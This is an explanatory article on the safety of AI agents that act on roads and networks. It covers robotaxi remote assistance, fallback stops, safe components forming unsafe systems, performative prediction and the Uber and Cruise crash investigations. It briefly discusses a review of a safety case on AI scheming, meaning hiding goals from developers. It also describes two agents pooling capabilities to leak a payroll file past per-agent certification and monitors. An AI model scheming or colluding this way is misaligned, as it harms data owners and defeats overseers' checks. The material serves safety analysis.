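# Safety of AI agents in physical and networked environments

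## What changes when an AI system acts on people, machines and networks

Research on the safety of AI agents in physical and networked environments studies the harm AI systems can do when they move machines or operate computer accounts. These systems include driverless taxis, robot arms, delivery robots, and programs that send messages or change settings on live servers. They work among people, other machines and infrastructure that their developers mostly did not build and cannot control. Many of their failures arise from these interactions; for example, a car that drives well on an empty road can still block traffic at a crossroads.

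An agent is an AI system that selects from the actions available to it in order to reach a goal, and carries them out through software tools or a machine body. Alignment is the degree to which a system's behaviour matches what people want of it, but people disagree about whose wishes count. For example, a robotaxi's passenger wants to arrive soon, a cyclist alongside wants room, and the city wants the junction clear, so a manoeuvre that suits the passenger may not suit the cyclist or the city.

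People use "the AI" for the model, the system and the deployment alike. The model is the trained neural network, such as the one that labels objects in a robotaxi's camera images. The system is that network together with its surrounding software, sensors, steering and brakes. The deployment is the system in use among particular people and infrastructure, such as a fleet in one city with its passengers, depots, support staff and the mobile network that connects them.

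A hazard is a state of a system that leads to harm under some surrounding conditions. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on engineering software that contains machine learning, gives the example of a delivery robot that travels too fast along the pavement while failing to recognise pedestrians. If the pavement is empty, the robot harms no one. A third party is a person or organisation that a system affects but that neither operates it nor chose to use it, such as a pedestrian in the robot's path or a company whose server a software agent floods with requests. Operating conditions are the places, weather, traffic and other circumstances for which developers designed a system. Engineers of automated vehicles call these the "operational design domain". SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering association's standard vocabulary,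 describes a vehicle designed for use only on a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

### One robotaxi at one dark traffic signal

An AI system that acts on its surroundings works in a loop. It senses them, chooses an action, carries it out, and then senses surroundings that the action has changed. Suppose that a robotaxi approaches a junction where the traffic lights have lost power. Its software uses cameras and other sensors to estimate where the lanes, vehicles and pedestrians are and what the lights show. Every later step in the loop depends on this estimate. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026), a survey of research on machines that perceive and act in the physical world, describes how a single misclassified object can lead to flawed reasoning, then to an unsafe plan, then to a dangerous action. If the robotaxi's software classified the unlit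 signal as red, the car would keep waiting for a green light while the power was out.

Next the software selects a manoeuvre. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, an American arrangement in which all drivers stop and then take turns crossing. So the car stops, then edges forward. A driver on the left sees it stop and goes first. The car behind pulls up closer. The sensors register the new scene, which the robotaxi helped to produce by stopping, and the loop begins again.

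Waymo explains that the software may request confirmation from a person before the car crosses. This is called remote assistance, in which people at a distance respond to a machine's requests or guide it in uncertain situations. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that stops for an object that appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and instructs the vehicle to proceed.

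Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes the procedure in more detail. The remote worker sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video. The worker then answers a question, such as which lane a set of cones closes, or, in the hardest cases, proposes a path. The software keeps evaluating the scene throughout. It may move the car before an answer arrives if the way clears, and it may reject the worker's answer.

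Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any moment in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. It put the median one-way delay on the connection at about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Those figures exclude the time a request spends waiting for a free assistant, which could matter far more at a dark junction.

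Whether these workers are drivers is disputed. Waymo says they give advice. Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that they are human drivers "in a very real sense", although not full teleoperators. SAE International defines driving by real-time steering, braking and acceleration, so under its definition a person who only answers questions is not driving. That definition does not measure how much the safety of a crossing depends on the worker's answer. A car that goes only because a remote worker approved it has depended a good deal on that person's judgement.

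When no usable answer comes, or the car cannot otherwise continue its trip safely, it should enter a minimal risk condition, a stopped or reduced state that lowers the chance of a crash. SAE International requires a stable stop but does not specify where, so the vehicle may halt in its lane, pull out of traffic, or drive itself back to a depot. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a letter to a US senator, gives the example of one of the company's driverless lorries pulling safely off the freeway if a remote worker fails to respond. A car in the middle of a city junction may have no safe place to stop within reach.

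Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the definition of a minimal risk condition should include a minimum standard. Without one, almost any stationary car could count as having reached that condition, including one that blocks a fire engine. His argument relies on SAE International's levels of automation. A Level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, while a Level 3 system may rely on a person who stands ready to take over. If a robotaxi simply pauses in a live lane until help arrives, in a way that a human driver would not, Smith thinks Level 3 is arguably the proper label.

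International rule-makers have been moving to the term "mitigated risk condition". In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Stopping in the lane is still a possible end state under the new term, as are stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway, and going to the nearest parking spot, according to a summary of draft UN guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*.

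### How this differs from a chatbot that only answers

A chatbot that only answers produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. The text can still do harm. *Safety* points out that medical software that recommends the wrong radiation treatment is dangerous if the physician follows the recommendation. But the physician has a chance to notice the error first. With an agent, people have less time to notice an error before it takes effect, or no time at all.

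Some actions cannot be undone. A user can ignore a bad answer, and an administrator can restore a deleted file if a backup exists, but nobody can reverse a collision or recall a confidential document that a software agent has sent to the wrong customer. Programmers can often test an action first on an exact copy of the software environment. They can only simulate a street, and a good result in simulation is only an estimate of how a self-driving car will behave on a real one.

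An AI system that acts in the world can cause harm by stopping. Unlike a chatbot that gives no answer, a halted car takes up road space. Fortune (2025) reported that during a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, some robotaxis stopped in the middle of intersections and other cars had to swerve around them. A hovering drone that cuts its motors falls, and a software agent that pauses halfway through moving a set of accounts may leave customers locked out of both the old service and the new one. Engineers therefore can't use "if in doubt, do nothing" as a general rule, and have to work out for each situation which kind of inaction is safe and for how long. The same difficulty affects remote help, which has limits when a vehicle or the public needs urgent intervention, as Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) observed.

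Third parties bear risk without having agreed to it. When a passenger orders a ride in an automated vehicle, for example, the pedestrian on the crossing and the ambulance crew behind have no say. Third parties can also be burdened without being injured. Smith argues that first responders in San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising the development and operation of automated vehicles. A company that counts only crashes and passenger complaints would miss this burden.

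Agents also share resources, such as roads, servers, radio links and the attention of support staff. Through these, a change in one part of a system can alter the behaviour of another, which engineers call coupling. Smith describes robotaxis that blocked other robotaxis, and notes that freeing them could mean moving certain cars first, which is hard if the software and support staff treat each car as independent. Sharing also makes common-cause failure possible, in which many units fail at once because they depend on the same thing or respond alike to the same event. For example, a thousand cars with the same software may all handle a dark traffic signal in the same way, whereas human drivers would handle it in many different ways, some of them badly.

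Finally, people adapt to the machine. SAE International cites over-reliance caused by complacency as a reason to monitor people who use driving automation, chiefly at Levels 2 and 3, where a person must supervise the system or be ready to take over. Bystanders and public services adapt too. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars. If drivers noticed that robotaxis always give way, they might well start pushing in ahead of them, and a safety record from the first months of a service would then no longer reflect current traffic.

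### Reliability and safety

Reliability means that a part does what its specification says, and engineers often express it as the average time between failures. Safety means the absence of unacceptable harm. People easily confuse the two because a part that never fails seems harmless.

*Safety* uses an example from Nancy Leveson, a researcher in safety engineering, to show how reliability differs from safety. Thicker walls make a tank of pressurized flammable gas more reliable because it bursts less often. But when a thick wall does fail, it may do so at a much higher pressure and cause a more violent explosion, so the tank is reliable but unsafe. If the tank instead has thinner walls and a valve that releases gas when the pressure gets too high, the walls are less reliable, but the pressure never reaches the point at which a rupture would do great harm. An engineer who inspected only the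 thin wall could not know it was safe to use, because its safety depends on the valve.

The robotaxi's request for confirmation can fail in the same way as the thick-walled tank. If the specification tells the software to send a question and keep the car still until an answer arrives, the software can follow it exactly and still leave the car blocking an ambulance, even though no part has broken. *Safety* lists three common causes of such accidents: parts that each work as specified interact in a way nobody foresaw, a designer's assumption about the world is wrong, or someone operates the system outside the scenario it was built for.

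Much of the technical work on making AI models dependable concerns reliability, including robustness, which has an exact definition. A model *f* is robust at an input *x* if *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) for every input *x′* with *d*(*x*, *x′*) < ε, where *d* measures how far apart two inputs are and ε sets the limit on what counts as a small change. For a model that recognises road signs, this might mean that it still classifies a stop sign as a stop sign when the image is slightly rotated, blurred by rain or low in contrast. Someone has to choose *d*, and that choice determines which changes the model should be robust against. No useful classifier meets the condition everywhere, because some inputs are always within ε of inputs that it assigns to a different class. Where the condition holds, it guarantees only that the prediction stays the same under small changes. The prediction may be consistently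 wrong, or it may be right but of little help, as when the model reads the sign correctly and the car then stops across a tram line.

*Safety* advises treating every trained model as an unreliable component and building protection around it, such as people who can step in, limits enforced outside the model, independent detection of mistakes, and barriers that keep a fault from spreading. Remote assistance and the minimal risk condition are protections of this kind, but they are part of the system and can also fail. The chapter also holds that a model by itself cannot be unsafe, only a system in its surroundings. Other researchers dispute this.

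### Action, decision and human-centred safety

Some writers on physical AI, by which they mean AI that senses and acts on the physical world in a continuous loop, divide its safety into action safety, decision safety and human-centred safety. Action safety concerns physical limits, such as a robot arm stopping before its force on a person's hand passes a set level. Decision safety concerns whether the action was right in its context. A robot that puts a soft toy on a hot stove may stay within every speed and force limit and still start a fire. Human-centred safety concerns whether people can predict, understand and trust the machine over the long term, as when a household robot keeps a comfortable distance and moves so that people around it can see where it is heading.

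These writers think existing methods handle action safety well but leave decision safety almost unprotected. Their claim about action safety is truer of a force-limited factory arm than of a car in traffic, where the software relies on the same fallible perception to avoid a collision as it does for every other choice. For the robotaxi at the dark signal, action safety means braking in time to avoid the car in front, decision safety means not stopping in the middle of the junction, and human-centred safety means other drivers can tell whether it is about to go.

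The division fits less well when the agent has no body. A program that manages customer accounts exerts no force, so action safety has no obvious counterpart there. But whether it should delete a particular set of records is still a question of decision safety, and the people who work with it can find its next action just as hard to predict.

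## Theory: why safe components can make an unsafe system

Before a company lets an AI model drive a car or run an email account, it usually tests the model by itself, for instance by counting how many pedestrians it recognises in recorded images. Much of the theory in this field turns on an argument that such tests cannot establish that a deployment is safe. The argument has three premises:

1. Whether an act does harm depends on the surroundings and on what others do.
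2. Tests of a model alone do not settle what the surroundings will be or what others will do.
3. Deployment at scale changes both.

The first two premises are nearly enough to establish the conclusion. The third addresses the obvious suggestion of testing the whole system on a few streets first. If a thousand cars change the traffic in a way that ten do not, a trial with ten cars will miss that change.

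### The same act in different surroundings

Whether an action is safe depends on the situation. Hard braking by a robotaxi can save a cyclist who falls in front of it, but it can also cause a crash if a lorry is following closely on an icy road. Deleting a thousand old records frees storage space, but it can break another team's program that still reads them.

The same request to a chatbot can likewise be harmless or harmful depending on its context, which is the starting point of *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025). A filter that checks only the content will therefore block some legitimate users and let some adversaries through, wherever its designers draw the line.

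The best-known statement of this idea is *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024). It uses the example of phishing, in which a fraudster emails people to make them open a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a project deadline is close. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model that writes the email never receives. To make the model refuse every phishing email, a developer would have to make it refuse to write any emails.

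Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, including sexual images of children, which are wrong whatever anyone does with them, and the reproduction of memorised copyrighted text. Physical machines have near-exceptions too, such as a car that accelerates towards a person it has detected. In these cases, a test of the model can give nearly conclusive evidence of danger.

Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they say the argument applies less strongly to accidents. That limit matters here because a robotaxi has far more context than a chatbot. Its cameras show the lorry behind, but not what its driver will do next or how many other cars in the fleet are waiting for the same remote assistant.

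### What a test of the model leaves open

According to *Safe for Whom?* (2025), most safety evaluations of language models use isolated prompts and responses and leave out the interface, the user and the user's purpose. These omissions can change the result. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports an experiment with scaffolds, the instructions and software that developers put around a model. The same scaffold raised one model to the maximum score on one measure and left another model's score unchanged, so its effect on the first model did not predict its effect on the second.

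Sometimes a developer does not specify what its evidence covers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's written argument that a model could not scheme, meaning pursue its own goals while hiding this from its developers. The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its memory, tools and guardrails. They also found that the argument covered "internal deployment" without giving full details of which teams would use the model or for what.

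A developer can reply that a good test varies the surroundings. If a driving model handles ten thousand simulated junctions, some with dead signals and aggressive drivers, the developer has learned something about every real junction that resembles them. The reply is fair, so the second premise would be false if it meant that developers learn nothing about deployment from model tests.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of models that predict how their surroundings will develop, gives an example of a claim that a model test can support. The claim is that a model's forecasts of pedestrians' positions are calibrated over three seconds on city routes that were not in its training data. Calibrated means that, of the spots to which the model gives a 10% chance of a pedestrian, about 10% turn out to have one. The survey warns against drawing a stronger conclusion about the whole system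 from such evidence. A car with calibrated forecasts can still brake too late, for example because its planning software gives them too little weight.

*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or the deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Cullen's claim is about where to put safeguards, while Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is about where safety can be assessed, and both can be true. Training a driving model to leave cyclists more room probably lowers the risk in almost every city, but finding out whether the fleet is safe enough in a particular city still requires examining that city. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that they do not regard work on models as useless.

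The remaining dispute is largely about how much effort and regulation to direct at models. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* describes one side as arguing that developers can prevent some harmful outputs most efficiently while building the model, and the other as arguing that limits on models impede useful applications and prevent little harm.

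Some writers draw a much stronger conclusion than the premises support. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) claims that model-level safety "will always fail", and gives reasons such as operational incentives, missing logs and harm to third parties. These are reasons to think that work on models is insufficient, as brakes are insufficient for road safety, but they don't show that it always fails.

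### Two safe agents that are unsafe together

Suppose one software agent can read a company's payroll file but cannot send messages outside the company, while a second can send such messages but cannot read the file. Neither agent can leak the file alone, but together they can if the first passes the contents to the second.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves the general result that two agents may be able to reach a forbidden goal by combining their capabilities, even if neither can reach any forbidden goal alone. The proof needs only three capabilities, two of which together unlock the third. The problem could not arise if unlocking a capability only ever required one other, because one of the agents could then reach alone anything the pair could reach. A reviewer who draws a diagram in which each arrow runs from one capability to another will therefore miss the danger.

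*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) contains a short proof that no certificate for single agents can exactly determine which pairs are safe. Suppose that a pair is safe if and only if both agents hold a certificate. In an invented example, agents A1 and A2 encrypt the payroll file, each with its own key, and agents B1 and B2 decrypt whatever they receive with the matching keys and post the result in public. A1 and B2 together post gibberish, which is safe, so both must hold certificates. The same is true of A2 and B1. A1 and B1 are therefore both certified, even though together they publish the payroll.

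This rules out a certificate that is right about every pair, but a stricter certificate is still possible. The inspector could refuse every agent that posts in public, though that would also exclude the harmless pairs. A monitor that reads every agent's context would also help, although *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* points out that the agents may belong to different parties, each with its own safeguards.

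Neither proof addresses how often dangerous combinations occur. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a review of how deployed AI systems fail, acknowledges the same limit in its own evidence, some of which comes from simulations and from testers who set out to cause failures. Such evidence can show that a mechanism is plausible but not that it is common.

### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

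Sociologists studied unsafe combinations of parts long before AI agents existed. Charles Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* attributes the accident to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The staff could have handled any one of them alone. Together they produced correct but misleading instrument readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

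Perrow explains such accidents by two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. Shared components, feedback loops and indirect readings add to this complexity. In a tightly coupled system, trouble spreads before anyone can step in, because the process cannot be paused, its steps have a fixed order, and there is little slack. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when part of it fails, people understand what is happening but cannot stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a dean can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow thinks that rare but serious accidents are inevitable in such systems.

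A robotaxi fleet seems to have some of each property, since its cars share remote assistants and can block one another. How tightly the cars are coupled depends on where they are. A car in a depot can wait an hour for an answer, but a car in a junction holds up traffic within seconds. The fleet also faces a dilemma Perrow describes. Fast-spreading trouble calls for central control, but only people on the spot may understand an unexpected interaction. For example, remote staff can see that fifty cars have stopped, but they may need the police officer at the junction to tell them which one has to move first.

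The two properties are hard to measure because no one can count unforeseen interactions. An investigator who calls a plant complex because it had a puzzling accident has not explained the accident. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins objects that Perrow's concepts are ill-defined and that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents. In a later article, *Issues in safety science*, Hopkins says that the theory fails to explain any real accident. Perrow concedes that the Bhopal chemical disaster, the Chernobyl explosion and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger were not the kind of accident his theory describes, because people made large and avoidable mistakes. In the theory's defence, he cites a study in which Wolf and Berniker measured both properties in chemical plants and found support for his predictions. Doing the same for a robotaxi fleet would require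 new measures, such as how long a car can stand still before it delays others.

Perrow also reports a case that went better than his theory might suggest. Many computers mishandled the date when the year 2000 arrived, but the failures stayed isolated. He took this as a sign that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought.

In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, the engineers Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) accept that the two properties raise risk but argue that Perrow is too pessimistic because he considered only one remedy, adding backups, which makes a system more complex. Designers can instead loosen the coupling. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far apart so that a controller has time to correct a mistake. A fleet operator could similarly forbid cars to enter a junction until the exit is clear. Dulac and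 colleagues also point out that Perrow neglected accidents in which every part works, and they propose treating safety as a problem of control.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

The third premise is that a deployment changes its own surroundings. In an invented traffic example, 1,000 drivers choose each morning between a main road, which always takes 20 minutes, and a side street, which takes 10 + *n*/50 minutes when *n* drivers use it. An app forecasts each day's travel times from the previous day's.

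Suppose the side street was empty on Monday and took 10 minutes. On Tuesday the app forecasts 10 minutes for it, so all 1,000 drivers take it and need 30 minutes. On Wednesday the app forecasts 30 minutes for the side street, so everyone takes the main road, and the side street is empty again. Following the forecasts makes everyone switch back and forth, although each forecast fits the previous day's data perfectly. The routes balance at *n* = 500, where both take 20 minutes.

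Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built a mathematical theory of such feedback. Let *θ* be the parameters of a model, the numbers that training sets. When people act on the model's predictions, they produce data with a distribution *D*(*θ*), which depends on *θ*. An observation *Z* from that distribution consists of some features and an outcome. The loss ℓ(*Z*; *θ*) measures how badly the model predicts that observation. The performative risk is the expected loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

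PR(*θ*) = E[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).

In repeated retraining, developers deploy a model, collect the data that result, choose the parameters with the lowest expected loss on those data, deploy the new model, and start again. Whether this settles down depends on three numbers:

- *ε* limits how strongly the data react to the model. If the parameters change by some distance, the distribution moves by at most *ε* times that distance. (The distance between two distributions is the least average distance by which one has to shift probability to turn one into the other.)
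- *β* limits how abruptly the slope of the loss changes. If the parameters or the data change by some distance, the slope with respect to *θ* changes by at most *β* times that distance.
- *γ* is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its best value of *θ*. A larger *γ* ties the best value down more firmly.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that if *ε* < *γ*/*β*, retraining converges to a unique stable point, a model that is best for the data that results from deploying it. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that point by at most *εβ*/*γ*. If *ε* ≥ *γ*/*β*, retraining may never converge.

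In the traffic example, a tiny change in the forecast around 20 minutes moves all 1,000 drivers at once, so no finite *ε* is large enough. Suppose instead that drivers react more gradually. If the forecast for the side street is *θ* minutes, 500 − *k*(*θ* − 20) drivers take it, so *k* drivers switch for each minute that the forecast changes. The side street then takes 20 − (*k*/50)(*θ* − 20) minutes, which gives *ε* = *k*/50. If the loss is the squared error of the forecast, *β* and *γ* are both 2, so retraining converges when *k* is below 50. With *k* = 25, forecasts that start at 30 minutes go to 15, then 22.5, then 18.75, and approach 20. With *k* = 50, they alternate between 30 and 10 forever.

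A stable forecast can still leave traffic worse than it could be. At equilibrium, every driver needs 20 minutes, as if the side street did not exist. If only 250 of the 1,000 drivers used the side street, they would need 15 minutes, and the average for all drivers would fall to 18.75 minutes. But that split would not last, because anyone on the main road would save time by switching. Stability does not guarantee a low performative risk either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) refers to an example in which retraining converges to the point where that risk is highest.

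The theorem also needs assumptions that real deployments may break. It treats *D*(*θ*) as fixed, so the same model must produce the same data whenever developers deploy it, whereas real drivers may learn to distrust the app. It also needs the loss to curve around one best value of the model's parameters, which the loss of a large neural network does not do. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the conditions fails. Perdomo and colleagues ran simulations on real credit data, but they modelled how applicants would react. For an actual fleet, somebody would have to measure the reaction, which a test of the model alone can't do. With ten cars in a large city, the reaction may be close to zero, so how far the third premise holds depends on the size of the deployment.

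### A queue for remote help

Scale can also cause trouble without any learning. In a hypothetical example, a fleet has 800 cars and 10 remote assistants. Each request takes an assistant 30 seconds, so one assistant can answer 120 requests an hour and all ten can answer 1,200. A car that asks for help stands still until it gets an answer.

On an ordinary day the fleet sends 200 requests an hour, or one per car every four hours. Handling them takes 6,000 seconds of work per hour, which keeps fewer than 2 of the 10 assistants busy, so the company might well think it has hired too many.

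Then a power cut darkens the traffic signals, and each moving car sends 5 help requests an hour. If all 800 cars kept moving, they would send 4,000 requests an hour, but the assistants can answer only 1,200. So cars stop and wait. A waiting car sends no new requests, so the number of moving cars falls to 1,200 / 5 = 240, where requests match the assistants' capacity. The other 560 cars stand still. On average, a car drives for 12 minutes and then waits for 28.

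Up to about 1.5 requests per car per hour, the assistants keep up and nearly all the cars move. Above that rate, the number of moving cars falls quickly. It falls further if stopped cars block the road and cause the others to make requests more often, with only 150 still moving at 8 requests an hour.

No part of this fleet has failed. The cars request help when they are unsure, and the assistants answer in 30 seconds. A test with one car would show no waiting time, and a year of ordinary days would show eight assistants idle. Waymo has more assistants per car than this example and lets some cars move on without an answer. A fleet like that can handle more requests, but it still has a limit.

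### Whether this is a matter of alignment

On a narrow view of alignment, a system is aligned if it does what its operator intends, and everything else is safety engineering. Each of the 560 stopped cars is aligned on this view, since it sent a request for help as its operator intended, and the company's mistake was in its staffing plan. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) comes close to this view when it describes alignment as "robust reasonable compliance" and says that it is not about loving humanity. *AI Safety for Dummies Like Me*, a beginner's summary, similarly separates alignment, or making models do what we want, from robustness, monitoring and improvements to factors outside the model.

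The narrow view has the advantage that researchers can check it, by asking the operator what it wanted and comparing that with what the system did. It also limits researchers' work to problems they can address, since someone who trains driving models can't do much about how many people work at a remote centre. But whether the system did what the operator wanted depends on what one counts as the system. Although each car did what the operator intended, the fleet as a whole did not, because no operator wants 560 cars standing in the road.

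The broad view includes the interests of everyone affected in the target. It differs most from the narrow view when the operator is satisfied. Suppose a company finds it cheapest to let empty cars circle a residential street all night. The cars do what the company wants but keep the residents awake. *Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025) gives a real example from social media, where recommendation systems are technically sound and maximise engagement, as the platforms want, but amplify polarisation and misinformation. Under the narrow view, these systems count as aligned, and the harm is left to regulators.

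*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* moves towards the broad view by arguing that evaluators of alignment should study the system, the interaction and the user, but a pedestrian or a sleepless resident is not a user. The word "reasonable" in the narrow formula may cover some of what the broad view covers, because a reasonable employee would not block an ambulance just because the instructions said to wait.

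The broad view also has a serious problem, because the people affected want different things, as the passenger, the cyclist and the city do at a junction. A developer can't act on a target that includes all of them until somebody decides how much each interest counts. It is not obvious that a robotaxi company should make that decision for a whole city.

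## Crash investigations: when a person is the backup

An accident investigation traces an actual event back to the machine decisions, human acts and company choices behind it, whereas proofs and hypothetical fleets can show that a kind of failure is possible. In three American cases, the developers of self-driving cars had people in place to supervise or advise the software. A test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, and another passed a loading school bus in Austin, Texas, in January 2026.

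### How investigators work

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can investigate defects and bring about recalls, but the NTSB can only make recommendations. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that companies and regulators often don't follow them. His list of unacceptable responses through 2021 includes NHTSA's responses to both recommendations it received after the Tempe crash.

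Crash investigators collect much more evidence than the damaged vehicle. The NTSB's final report on the Tempe crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), draws on the driving software's log, video from a camera that faced the operator, her phone and employment records, and blood tests of the pedestrian. Investigators also visited the road at the hour of the crash and found that people could see considerably better there than the dashcam video suggests. Much of the evidence came from Uber, the company under investigation, but investigators could check some of it, such as the car's speed, against separate recorders that Volvo had built into the vehicle.

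The NTSB determines the probable cause of an accident, not legal liability, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. The pedestrian in Tempe broke Arizona law by crossing away from a crosswalk, but the NTSB listed this only as a further factor. It also named Uber's poor risk assessment as a contributing cause, even though federal safety self-assessments were voluntary at the time.

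A preliminary report usually appears within a month or two and gives initial facts but no cause. The final report, which Koopman expects to take 12 to 24 months in the school bus case, names the probable cause and makes recommendations. The account can change between the two. In the preliminary report on the Tempe crash, the operator said she had been watching the driving system's display and had not used her phones before the crash (Connecticut Public, 2018). By the time of the final report, investigators had records showing that she had been streaming a television show on her phone.

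### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 on a Sunday evening, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had been travelling at about 45 mph. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response to her |
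|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Plan to steer around her |
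| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Alert to the operator, plan to slow gradually |

Each time the software reclassified the object, it stopped using the record of where the object had been. Someone who has been moving sideways for three seconds is plainly crossing the road, but the software repeatedly treated the pedestrian as a new object with no past movement. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

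At 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³, which Uber defined as an emergency. Uber had programmed a one-second pause in emergencies because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but nothing alerted her. If braking within the limits could still prevent a collision after the pause, the car would brake. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

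By then, braking within Uber's limits could have slowed the car only slightly. The car had about 22 metres left, and deceleration that rises by 5 m/s² each second takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². By a rough calculation, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. Immediate braking, limited only by the road's grip, might just have stopped it in time.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with its braking system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

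The operator was the last safeguard. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact and back up about 1 second before. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck the woman. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

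In its final report, the NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Researchers have also studied this tendency in experiments. The operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one, and it rarely reviewed video of its operators, although it could. The NTSB listed weak oversight, poor risk assessment and the lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and traced all of them to an inadequate safety culture.

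How to rank these causes is a matter of judgement. The operator's inattention was the most immediate cause, but Uber had built a system in which one person's attention was the only protection against a known weakness in the software. Changing that system would do more to prevent another crash than replacing the operator, because a new operator could also get bored and would still be the only protection.

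A better model alone would very probably have prevented this death. The car was 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before impact, and even within Uber's braking limits it needed only about 140 feet to stop. Other changes might also have prevented the death with the same model, such as adding a second operator or keeping an object's movement history when its classification changed. Uber made both changes after the crash. It also made the car brake to reduce the severity of a collision and enabled Volvo's emergency braking while its own system was driving.

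Hindsight makes the warning signs look clearer than they were, because everyone who reads the table already knows that the object is a woman crossing the road. A bicycle in the next lane is an ordinary sight, and Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The crash was also unusual among Uber's accidents. The company's records for the preceding 18 months contain 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle struck the test car, usually from behind, and a safety programme based only on the Tempe crash would do little to prevent such collisions.

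### San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, operated taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then started moving again to pull over, dragging her with it. *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (SiliconANGLE, 2024) gives the distance as 20 feet.

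According to Fortune (2024), the software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. Pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition is often sensible after a minor side collision. Here a person was under the car, so any movement was dangerous, and the manoeuvre caused a second crash.

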